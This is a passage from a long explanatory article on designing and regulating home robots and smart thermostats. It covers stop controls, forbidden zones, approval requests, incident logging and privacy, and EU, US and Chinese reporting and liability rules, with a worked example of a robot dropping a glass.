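| Asleep | A loud alarm | Very little in the first minute | A ban on risky jobs at night |
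| Out | A message, if they read it | Refuse a request or call a neighbour | Jobs that can wait until they return |
| At home but unable to use an app | Cold, noise, odd behaviour | Speak or turn a dial | Physical controls, and alerts that also go to a relative or carer |

### The stop that the operator didn't hear

Being in the room doesn't help a person stop a robot if the robot can't receive the order. The German weekly Die Zeit visited a Tau cleaning session in which the robot headed for furniture it was supposed to avoid. When a person tried to stop it, the robot didn't respond because the operator hadn't heard.

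Tau's rules make this kind of failure likely. According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), anyone present may stop the visit at any time, and customers can put a room, a corner or a glass cabinet off limits. But with the robot's microphones off, a spoken "stop" reaches neither the operator nor any software. A customer who stops the visit also loses the $30 fee unless Tau decides to refund it, which is a small reason to delay even when the robot might be about to damage something.

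### What a stop control must guarantee

A stop command has to work without the remote operator, the maker's servers or the internet. When a Tau operator's equipment overheated, for instance, any stop command sent through it would have been lost. The robot's own computer should recognise the word "stop" and act on it. The command also has to override every other source of commands, including the policy, the operator and an owner steering from a phone.

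Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot without needing an account, a password or the robot's name, since a guest may not have these. The robot should confirm the stop with a light and a sound within about half a second, so that a person who gets no confirmation knows to try another way.

Voice, touch and app controls have different weaknesses. The times below are rough guesses, and the distances assume the robot is walking at 1.4 metres per second, the speed 1X's *NEO* lists for its humanoid.

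| Way to stop | Time needed | Distance walked | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1 second | 1.4 m | Loud rooms, or a person who can't speak |
| Button on the robot | 3 seconds | 4.2 m | The person can't reach it, or would have to reach past a moving arm |
| Phone app | 10 seconds | 14 m | The phone is in another room or has no connection |

The app is far too slow for an emergency nearby, but it is the only one of the three that works when the resident is away from home. Several ways to stop the robot help most when they fail for different reasons. If the robot misses one shout in ten and the button is out of reach one time in five, then both fail one time in 50 if the failures are unrelated. They may well be related, because a resident pinned to the floor can't reach the button and may not have the breath to shout. A wireless button worn around the neck would help.

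A film on television will sometimes trigger a voice-activated stop. This wastes only a minute, but someone could lose a finger if the recogniser misses a real command, so the maker should make it sensitive, though not so sensitive that the family turns it off.

After a stop, the robot should go to its safe state and stay there until someone who can see the robot releases it. Otherwise, an operator who doesn't know why a resident shouted could restart it while a child's hand is still in the way. On a thermostat, "stop" should cancel the learned schedule and hold an ordinary temperature.

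### Forbidden rooms, objects and hours

To forbid a room, a resident draws its outline on the robot's map, and the software blocks any command that would take the robot inside. The limit has to apply to the hands as well as the base. If the arm reaches 70 cm and the robot's estimate of its own position can be off by 10 cm, the base has to stay at least 80 cm from a forbidden glass cabinet, or the software has to check the position of each hand. The block also has to apply to a remote operator's commands, because a note on the operator's screen would depend on the operator remembering it.

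Forbidding an object is much harder than forbidding a room because the robot has to recognise the object. A robot that passes a vase ten times a day and recognises it 99% of the time will treat it as an ordinary object about once every ten days. Putting the vase in a forbidden room is safer.

Forbidden hours are the easiest limit to enforce because they require only a clock. A family can keep the vacuum off the landing at night, when people may walk to the bathroom in the dark, and a ban on mowing from dusk to dawn would protect hedgehogs, which are active at night. A robot should finish or safely interrupt its job before the forbidden hours begin. The limit shouldn't apply to heating that protects a resident or the pipes.

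### Approving risky acts and checking the record

Residents will read only a limited number of requests, so a robot should ask for approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Approval seems sensible for using heat or knives, handling medicine, throwing things away and opening the front door. A lock offers no protection if the robot opens the door to anyone who rings. This is a practical question for NEO's buyers, because The Robot Report lists opening doors for guests among the things NEO is meant to do from its first day.

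A useful request for approval includes a picture and describes the action, such as "Heat this dish in the microwave for two minutes?" The picture lets a parent notice if the dish is metal. If nobody answers, the robot should take that as a no and leave the job for later. It shouldn't treat approval for one dish as approval for every dish.

The daily record can be short. It should list the jobs the robot finished, gave up on or left undone, anything it broke or put somewhere new, who gave each order, and whether a person was controlling the robot. For a thermostat, one line may be enough: "Lowered the target to 15 °C at 14:10 because nobody seemed to be home." A resident who was home at the time can spot that mistake immediately.

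A robot that didn't notice a cracked bowl will record a successful wash, so residents still have to check the dishwasher now and then. The record can reveal when each person came home, so the household should agree on who can read it, and the machine should delete old entries after a few weeks unless something went wrong.

### Who may give orders

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, but only people the household has named should be able to start a risky job. When residents disagree about safety, the robot should follow the more cautious instruction, so if one parent allows it in the nursery and the other forbids it, it stays out. When they disagree about privacy, the person whose room it is should decide, even if someone else paid for the robot. Neither rule works well for heating, because both 17 °C and 24 °C can be the cautious choice for somebody. The household can set a range that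 is safe for its frailest member and let people adjust the temperature within it.

Children should be able to stop the robot and ask it to do harmless tasks, such as fetching a toy. A robot can't reliably judge age from a voice, and a recording can imitate a parent. It should therefore treat an unknown voice like a child's and require a code or a confirmed phone for anything risky. Guests can have the same permissions as children. They also need to know that the robot has cameras and whether somebody is watching through them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that people dealing with a robot may not know whether a remote operator or an AI is controlling it.

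A person with dementia may forget that there is a robot in the home and be frightened by it every morning. The stop control should work every time they use it, even if they use it ten times in an hour. After two or three stops, the robot should leave the room and notify a carer instead of trying again. The person may also ask the robot for tablets they have already taken, so medicines should be kept out of its reach.

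Relatives who set up a robot for a parent with dementia gain considerable power over that parent. 1X lets owners steer NEO remotely with an app and a headset, so a daughter in another city could move the robot and its camera through her mother's flat. This might save her mother's life after a fall, but the daughter could also get into the habit of checking up on her. The family should discuss remote access while the mother can still decide, and the robot should announce each remote visit aloud. Every household also needs a way to remove old accounts at the robot itself, because a former partner who set it up may otherwise keep access.

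### What NEO's owners can control

1X has described its controls in more detail than most makers of home robots. NEO is supposed to work autonomously by default. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X "Expert", an employee in the United States who sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. According to SMARTmania, the expert can connect only after the owner schedules the session and lets them in by voice or phone, and the rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the rings turn blue and that owners can end a task at any time.

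| Control | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sessions that the owner approves | The household from unannounced visits by an expert | Residents and guests whom the owner didn't ask |
| Coloured ear lights | People in the room from mistaking a person for the AI | Anyone who can't see the lights or doesn't know what they mean |
| Blurred people | Faces and bodies | Letters, medicines and the rest of the room |
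| Forbidden zones | Bedrooms and bathrooms from the robot's entry | Whatever the cameras can see through an open door |
| No cooking at first | The home from burns and fires caused by a robot at the stove | People whom the robot might fall on or bump into |
| Opting out of data sharing | Recordings from use in training | Sensor data that the robot sends to servers during some jobs |

The ear lights also show the robot's battery level and attention, so a guest could easily misread them. A spoken announcement that "a person is now driving" would be clearer. Blurring has to hide people in every frame, which is difficult. At 30 frames a second, an hour-long session has 108,000 frames, and a blurring program that missed 1% of them would leave people visible in 1,080.

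Forbidden zones limit a robot's usefulness, since a robot that never enters the bathroom can't clean it. Reports differ on whether NEO's zones are that strict. The Robot Report describes places where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes places it can't enter under remote control. The second version would let NEO clean the bathroom on its own, but would also allow its cameras in there, so buyers have reason to check which version is correct.

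NEO's restrictions go beyond the ban on cooking. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says it can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or very heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This is a sensible start because it removes several serious hazards without relying on the robot to make safe decisions or on a person to watch it.

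How well these controls work in a customer's home is still unknown. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the product information on its site as a general illustration, not a warranty, so buyers should check the final terms of sale for the controls they care about. NEO's hardware should be able to support an offline voice stop, because the robot has four microphones and 1X (2026) reports that safety-critical functions run on its onboard computer.

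### Watching for safety and protecting privacy

Supporters of remote supervision, as BGR describes their argument, compare operators to the housekeepers, electricians and plumbers whom households already let in, and who also see the unmade beds. An operator can notice when a robot is about to microwave a metal tin, and recordings of mistakes help engineers correct them. Børnich says 1X can't improve the product without its customers' data, and describes privacy as a sliding scale on which households that share more get a more capable robot.

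Critics reply that a recording differs from a visitor's memory because a company can store, copy and search it. The Gadgeteer reports that under Tau's terms, the company keeps footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, doesn't blur faces, and takes a permanent licence that continues after the account is closed. Deleting the video doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it. But Tau rules out facial recognition and selling the data, and it excludes bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Only operators in Tau's own building can watch the live video, but staff can open stored video from elsewhere.

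Sandoval, who researches social robots at the University of New South Wales, thinks the privacy risk is inherent in putting such a sophisticated machine in a home. That seems right for cameras, since a robot that handles objects has to see them. But makers can avoid part of the conflict between privacy and voice control. A maker could keep the microphones on, which Tau did not, and run a small program on the robot that listens for the word "stop", discards all other sound and sends the operator only an alert.

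Other parts of the conflict are harder to avoid. Blurring a resident hides whether they look hurt, and it may hide a child's fingers beside the gripper. The robot could blur faces but send clear images of hands, or remove the blur when someone calls for help. Both would reveal a little more for a specific safety benefit, which is easier to justify than recording everything in case it is useful later.

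### Leaked pictures and hijacked vacuums

SMARTmania reports that workers hired to label pictures taken by Roomba J7 robot vacuums in testers' homes shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but neither their consent nor the companies' contracts kept the pictures private. Both iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract.

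Outsiders have also gained access to household robots. In 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that strangers had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse through their speakers. In February 2026, The Verge reported that an owner who wanted to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller had unintentionally gained access to thousands of other people's machines, including camera images and floor plans. That this could happen by accident suggests the machines were poorly protected.

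Someone who hacked a humanoid robot could use its hands as well as its camera. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raises the prospect of someone ransacking a home by remote control. Børnich has acknowledged that a breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post, although 1X says it has several layers of protection.

Remote access is more secure when the robot, rather than a server, checks the owner's approval. If a server checks it, an intruder who controls the server can approve their own session. If the robot requires someone to press a button on its body, the intruder can't get in without help from inside the house. However, an operator then couldn't help while the family was out, so a household might allow remote sessions only when someone is home. A cover that closes over the cameras while the robot charges would protect the household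 for many hours a day while barely reducing safety.

### How people treat alerts and machines at home

Smoke alarms provide some of the best evidence on false alerts in real homes. In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (2008), Mueller and colleagues randomly assigned 761 households in King County, Washington, to receive either ionization alarms, which cooking sets off more easily, or photoelectric ones. After nine months, 20% of the ionization alarms and 5% of the photoelectric alarms no longer worked, most commonly because someone had disconnected them or removed the battery. Because the assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that the type of alarm mattered. People may also disable a robot's alarms if false ones annoy them, even if each false alarm is harmless.

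For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest thermostat, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. Most liked the device overall, but it couldn't infer why someone had changed the temperature, and some people developed workarounds to stop it from learning the wrong thing. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that a thermostat should show a "just for today?" prompt when someone turns the dial.

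People may rely on a robot too much even after seeing it fail. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem et al., 2015) tested this with 40 people in a research house. The robot made odd requests, such as throwing away someone's unopened letters or pouring orange juice on a plant. People who had watched it malfunction rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as the others to do what it asked. They were visitors in an experiment and may have assumed the researchers had everything under control, so residents might be more careful with their own belongings. Still, a maker shouldn't count on a household becoming watchful after the first few mistakes.

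Other households stop using the robot. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 small robots in homes for six months. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to keep using it at first, and useful for them to continue later. Giving up on a robot is a reasonable way for a household to exercise control, but the unused robot may still have a working camera, an internet connection and software that nobody updates. After a month without use, it should disconnect from the internet and close its camera cover until someone presses a button to wake it.

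## Recording incidents and meeting legal duties

A household with a robot will eventually find something broken, often without having seen it happen. Unless the robot kept a record, the maker can only guess whether the cause was a worn gripper pad, a bad update or a remote operator, and each calls for a different fix.

### What the machine should record

To reconstruct a failure, an investigator needs:

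- camera images, joint positions and forces from before and after it, including the exact images that the policy received
- the policy's commands and the commands that reached the motors, because a safety filter may have changed them
- the versions of the model, the filter and the map, and any random numbers the policy started from, without which engineers can't replay its decision exactly
- the runtime monitor's scores, even if they never passed the alarm threshold
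- who was in control at each moment: the policy, a remote operator or an owner with a phone

All of these records need the same clock, or the video will show the hand in a different place from the joint data.

Video takes up most of the space in a robot's logs. Four cameras producing 4 megabits a second each fill about 58 gigabytes in eight hours, while readings and commands for 50 joints, recorded 200 times a second, fill only 2.3 gigabytes. The robot can therefore keep all its joint data for a week but hold video in a continuously overwritten ten-minute buffer. After a fall, a hard impact, an alarm, an emergency stop or a spoken "keep that", the robot should save the previous minute of video and the next 30 seconds.

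This buffer is useless for silent failures. By the time the household finds a cracked wooden bowl in the morning, the robot has overwritten the video of it loading the bowl. A single picture of the full rack, kept for a week, would be enough to explain the crack. A thermostat needs even less storage, since a year's record of the temperature, target, occupancy label and heater state, saved every five minutes, takes up less than 2 megabytes.

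### How long to keep it

A home humanoid can record every room it enters, the residents' voices and faces, the floor plan and the family's daily routine, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. In the United States, most privacy rules for such data come from state laws like California's. A sensible retention rule would delete the most private records first, unless someone was hurt.

| Record | Where it stays | When to delete it |
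|---|---|---|
| Video buffer | On the robot | After ten minutes |
| Joint data and pictures of finished jobs | On the robot | After a week |
| List of jobs, alarms and people in control | On the robot | After 30 days |
| Clip of minor damage | On the robot, unless the household agrees to send it | 90 days after the maker closes the case |
| Everything about an injury or a serious near miss | Encrypted copies with the household and the maker | When the time limit for legal claims has passed |
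| Software versions and changes | With the maker | After five years at the earliest |

Quick deletion also helps a maker that wants to get rid of evidence. Anyone who was hurt, including a guest, should therefore be able to freeze the record, and the maker shouldn't be able to delete a frozen record on its own.

### One broken glass

Suppose a robot is emptying the dishwasher when a glass slips from its gripper and shatters beside a barefoot child. Nobody is hurt. The father tells the robot to stop, then to save the recording, and agrees to send it to the manufacturer.

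The record shows that no remote operator was connected and that the safety filter hadn't changed any commands, which rules out both as causes. The policy, version 42, closed the gripper with a force of 4 newtons. Two seconds later the fingers snapped together, which means the glass was no longer between them. The monitor's score rose but stayed below the threshold.

Two rubber pads can hold a weight of up to twice the grip force times the friction coefficient. On dry glass, with a coefficient of 0.5, a grip of 4 newtons can hold 4 newtons of weight, and the glass weighs about 2. On wet glass, with a coefficient of 0.2, the same grip can hold only 1.6 newtons, so the glass slips. Engineers then feed the recorded images and random numbers to version 41, which grips with 6 newtons, enough to hold 2.4 newtons of wet glass. They had since retrained the policy to stop it crushing plastic cups,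 and it had learned to hold everything more gently.

The maker still has to find out whether this was a single accident. Version 42 has been on 1,000 of its 10,000 robots for two days, as the first stage of the rollout. If each robot lifts two wet glasses a day, those robots have lifted 4,000. At the old version's rate of one drop per 20,000 glasses, the maker would expect 0.2 drops. The maker has each robot search its own joint data for fingers that suddenly close on nothing and send back only a count. The counts add up to four drops, although only one family had complained. If version 42 were as good as the old one, the chance of four or more drops would be less than 1 in 10,000.

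The maker restores version 41 the same day and phones the owners of the 30 or so robots that are offline. It then retrains the policy with wet glasses and adds them to its regression tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 lifts without a drop would show that the new version drops fewer than one in 1,000. At 20 seconds a lift, that takes 17 hours. Showing that it matches version 41 would take 60,000 lifts, also without a drop, or two weeks on one test rig.

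Whether the maker must also tell anyone outside the company depends on where it sold the robot.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The recent delays to the EU's AI rules do not postpone it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

It isn't clear whether the EU's Machinery Regulation covers home humanoids. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives, such as ovens and Wi-Fi robot vacuums. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes service robots and robot mowers as machinery. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that does housework could plausibly be an appliance or machinery, because the Regulation doesn't define "household appliance".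 If it counts as an appliance, it still has to meet the safety rules for radio equipment, which weren't written for walking machines.

Where the Regulation does apply, the maker must design the machine to meet a list of safety requirements and document how it did so. The maker must pay particular attention to preventing objects the machine is holding from falling, so the broken glass could be evidence that the robot doesn't comply. Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over, which is difficult to achieve with two legs. If the maker has reason to believe that a machine already on sale breaks the rules, the maker must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the maker must immediately inform the national authorities.

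The Regulation is strictest about machine learning that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which an outside body must assess before sale. A network that stops the arm when it detects a child performs a safety function, but a policy that folds towels doesn't. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the classification depends on what a system is capable of as well as when it learns, which could bring in such networks. The European Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation, but its editors had not agreed on the part about AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A maker that launches a robot in January has to interpret the rule itself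 or pay for an outside assessment to be safe.

A machine that learns after sale must not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard. The maker's planned updates, such as a new learned model each week, don't count as a "substantial modification", because the definition covers only changes the maker didn't foresee or plan. Each new version must still meet the safety requirements.

The European Union also requires machines to log interventions in their software and the versions of their safety software for five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. Both logs exist only to prove compliance when a national authority asks, so this law doesn't entitle an injured guest to them.

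The Regulation requires national governments to send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" every five years. But the article that lists makers' duties doesn't require them to report close calls to anyone, so a government would learn about the glass beside the child only if somebody volunteered the information.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI inside a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of these rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, for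 which the AI Act generally allows 15 days.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises the change, arguing that investigators must be able to trace failures when AI replaces mechanical safeguards. Lawmakers made the change because they thought two overlapping laws would burden makers without adding protection. The critics' worry about records seems overstated, since the Machinery Regulation's logging requirements start in January. But no AI-specific duty to report serious incidents will cover machinery before August 2028 unless the Commission acts sooner.

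*EU AI Act News*, published by Mondaq, explains that connected appliances, as radio equipment, stay under the AI Act itself, and that the high-risk rules for products also start in August 2028. Those rules probably won't cover most appliances, because the Omnibus states that AI intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function, and a maker would describe a thermostat's occupancy model in those terms. However, the new definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers people's health. A model that lets a frail resident's house cool to 15 °C fits that description well, though it would be high-risk only if the thermostat also needed an outside assessment.

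### Hacked robots and injured people

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products. Its main requirements start in December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since September 2026, including to products already in homes, as Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* notes. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The strangers who shouted through Ecovacs vacuums would have triggered this duty. The DJI owner who accidentally reached thousands of other people's vacuums might not have, because the duty concerns malicious use. The Act does not cover accidents caused by the robot's own errors, such as dropping a glass.

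The main duty to report injuries comes from the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. When a maker learns that its consumer product has killed someone or seriously harmed their health, it must report the accident through an online portal without undue delay.

### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could cover an injury such as a guest's foot cut by the glass, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. 1X has promised NEO to foreign buyers only from 2027, so any robots that arrive in Europe on that schedule should fall under the new rules.

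The guest would have to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product however the company supplies it, including from the cloud. The old €500 threshold for property damage has gone, so in principle the guest could claim even for the broken glass. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally no more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

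Two of the changes matter especially for learned controllers. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker also can't escape liability by showing that the robot was fine when it left the factory if the defect came from an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of such an update when safety required one. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a product should count as within the maker's control for as long as the maker can send it updates. The maker of the glass-dropping robot would therefore be liable for a defect introduced by version 42, just as it would be for a faulty motor.

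Lawyers disagree about whether a maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time. Product Law Perspective (2026) argues that the software exception removes this defence as well. The Legal 500 describes the exception as removing only the defence that the defect arose later, and the wording of the Directive supports this narrower reading. The difference could decide a case about a learned controller, because the controller's maker will often say that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed the failure.

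The Directive also gives makers a reason to keep good records. If the guest presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the robot was defective. The maker can try to rebut the presumption, but that is hard without a log.

National governments first have to write the new EU Product Liability Directive into their own law. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany was well advanced in October but Spain was not. Matheson reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. In Britain, the Law Commission is still consulting on whether to treat software as a product.

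### The United States and China

Congress created the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 (CPSC, *FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025). Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that isn't sure may investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. The duty to report can apply even if nobody has been hurt. The four dropped glasses might require a report if the maker concludes that shards around bare feet are a substantial hazard.

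The Commission can order a company to stop selling a product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product. Most companies agree to a recall without an order. Either way, nobody may sell the recalled product, according to a Commission notice in KBEW 98 Country's *CPSC Posts Product Recalls and Product Safety Warnings to its Web Site*. CPSC's *News Releases* reports that in November 2026 a federal court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's challenge to the Commission. Amazon had sued over an order that made it responsible, as a distributor, for hazardous goods that other firms sold through its warehouses. The ruling could matter to someone who buys a cheap robot from a seller with no American office.

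Makers can carry out some recalls through a software update, without owners returning anything. In 2014, Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because people could silence them by accident with a wave of the hand, and it repaired them with an update that switched the feature off. A software recall is quick, and the maker can tell exactly which machines have installed the fix. But a maker can also easily hide the recall by putting the repair for a dangerous fault into an ordinary weekly update, and owners may never learn that they were at risk. In the US, the maker must still report the fault even if it has sent the fix.

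There doesn't appear to be any federal safety rule specifically for household humanoids, or any specific federal rule on how hard a home robot may hit a child. UL 3300, a standard for consumer and service robots, is voluntary. Three senators wrote to the Commission about AI early in 2026, but their letter concerned children's toys, according to Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI?* (2026). The most direct federal action on home robots has been about security. In July, the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign "advanced robotic devices", a term that also covers robot vacuums and mowers, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*.

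China's national standard for personal care robots, GB/T 36530, adopts the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. The "T" means the standard is voluntary. Under China's binding general recall rules for consumer goods, makers must report a product within two working days if it has caused, or may cause, death or serious injury.

The table shows how the European and American reporting duties would apply to five events.

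| Event | European Union, from January 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A glass breaks and nobody is hurt | Only if it suggests that the robot breaks the safety rules and presents a risk | Only if it points to a defect that could be a substantial hazard |
| A guest needs surgery on a cut foot | Yes, as an accident | Probably |
| A stranger takes over the robot through a software flaw | Yes, within 24 hours | Only if somebody could get hurt |
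| A humanoid falls 20 cm from a toddler | As for the glass | As for the glass |
| A robot needs help 12 times a day | No | No |

A single near miss may count as evidence of a defect, but nobody has to record how many occur, and no authority collects intervention rates or hours of use. A company therefore does not have to disclose the number of falls per thousand robot-hours, which would be the best measure of the danger to a toddler.

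### Should makers have to report in public?

The public also doesn't see most of these reports. American law restricts what the Commission may publish about a company's report before a recall, although consumers can post their own complaints on the Commission's website, SaferProducts.gov.

Crash reporting rules for self-driving cars offer a different model. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. Under the 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. The agency publishes the data, though companies can ask it to withhold some details.

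The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, gives one reason to make accident reports compulsory for home robots, as they are for robotaxis. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. Because the reports were compulsory, the agency could penalise the omission, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. A home robot maker that left a similar detail out of a voluntary safety report would risk much less. Public reports would also let makers learn from one another's accidents and give buyers better evidence than a demonstration video.

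Opponents can fairly reply that raw counts mislead. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Suppose one robot maker reports 40 injuries in 2 million hours and another reports ten in 100,000 hours. The first has four times as many injuries but one-fifth the injury rate. A maker that searches its logs carefully will also report more incidents than one that waits for complaints. Intervention counts are even easier to distort. May Mobility objected that companies count interventions differently, and the same problem affected California's old comparisons of how often test drivers took over. A robot maker could also improve its score by making its robots ask for help less often.

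Privacy is a stronger objection to reporting incidents in homes than on roads, because road crashes happen in public. A report that a robot fell on a two-year-old in a small town could identify the family even without naming them.

These are good reasons to design the reports carefully, but they don't justify having none. Makers could send the regulator a full account of every injury and of every fall or dropped object within a metre of a person. The regulator could then publish only quarterly totals for each model version, alongside hours of use and the number of interventions, counted under a shared definition. A small maker might have to pool several quarters so that no family could be identified. The maker in the glass example would have had little trouble complying, because its robots had already counted the drops without sending any pictures.
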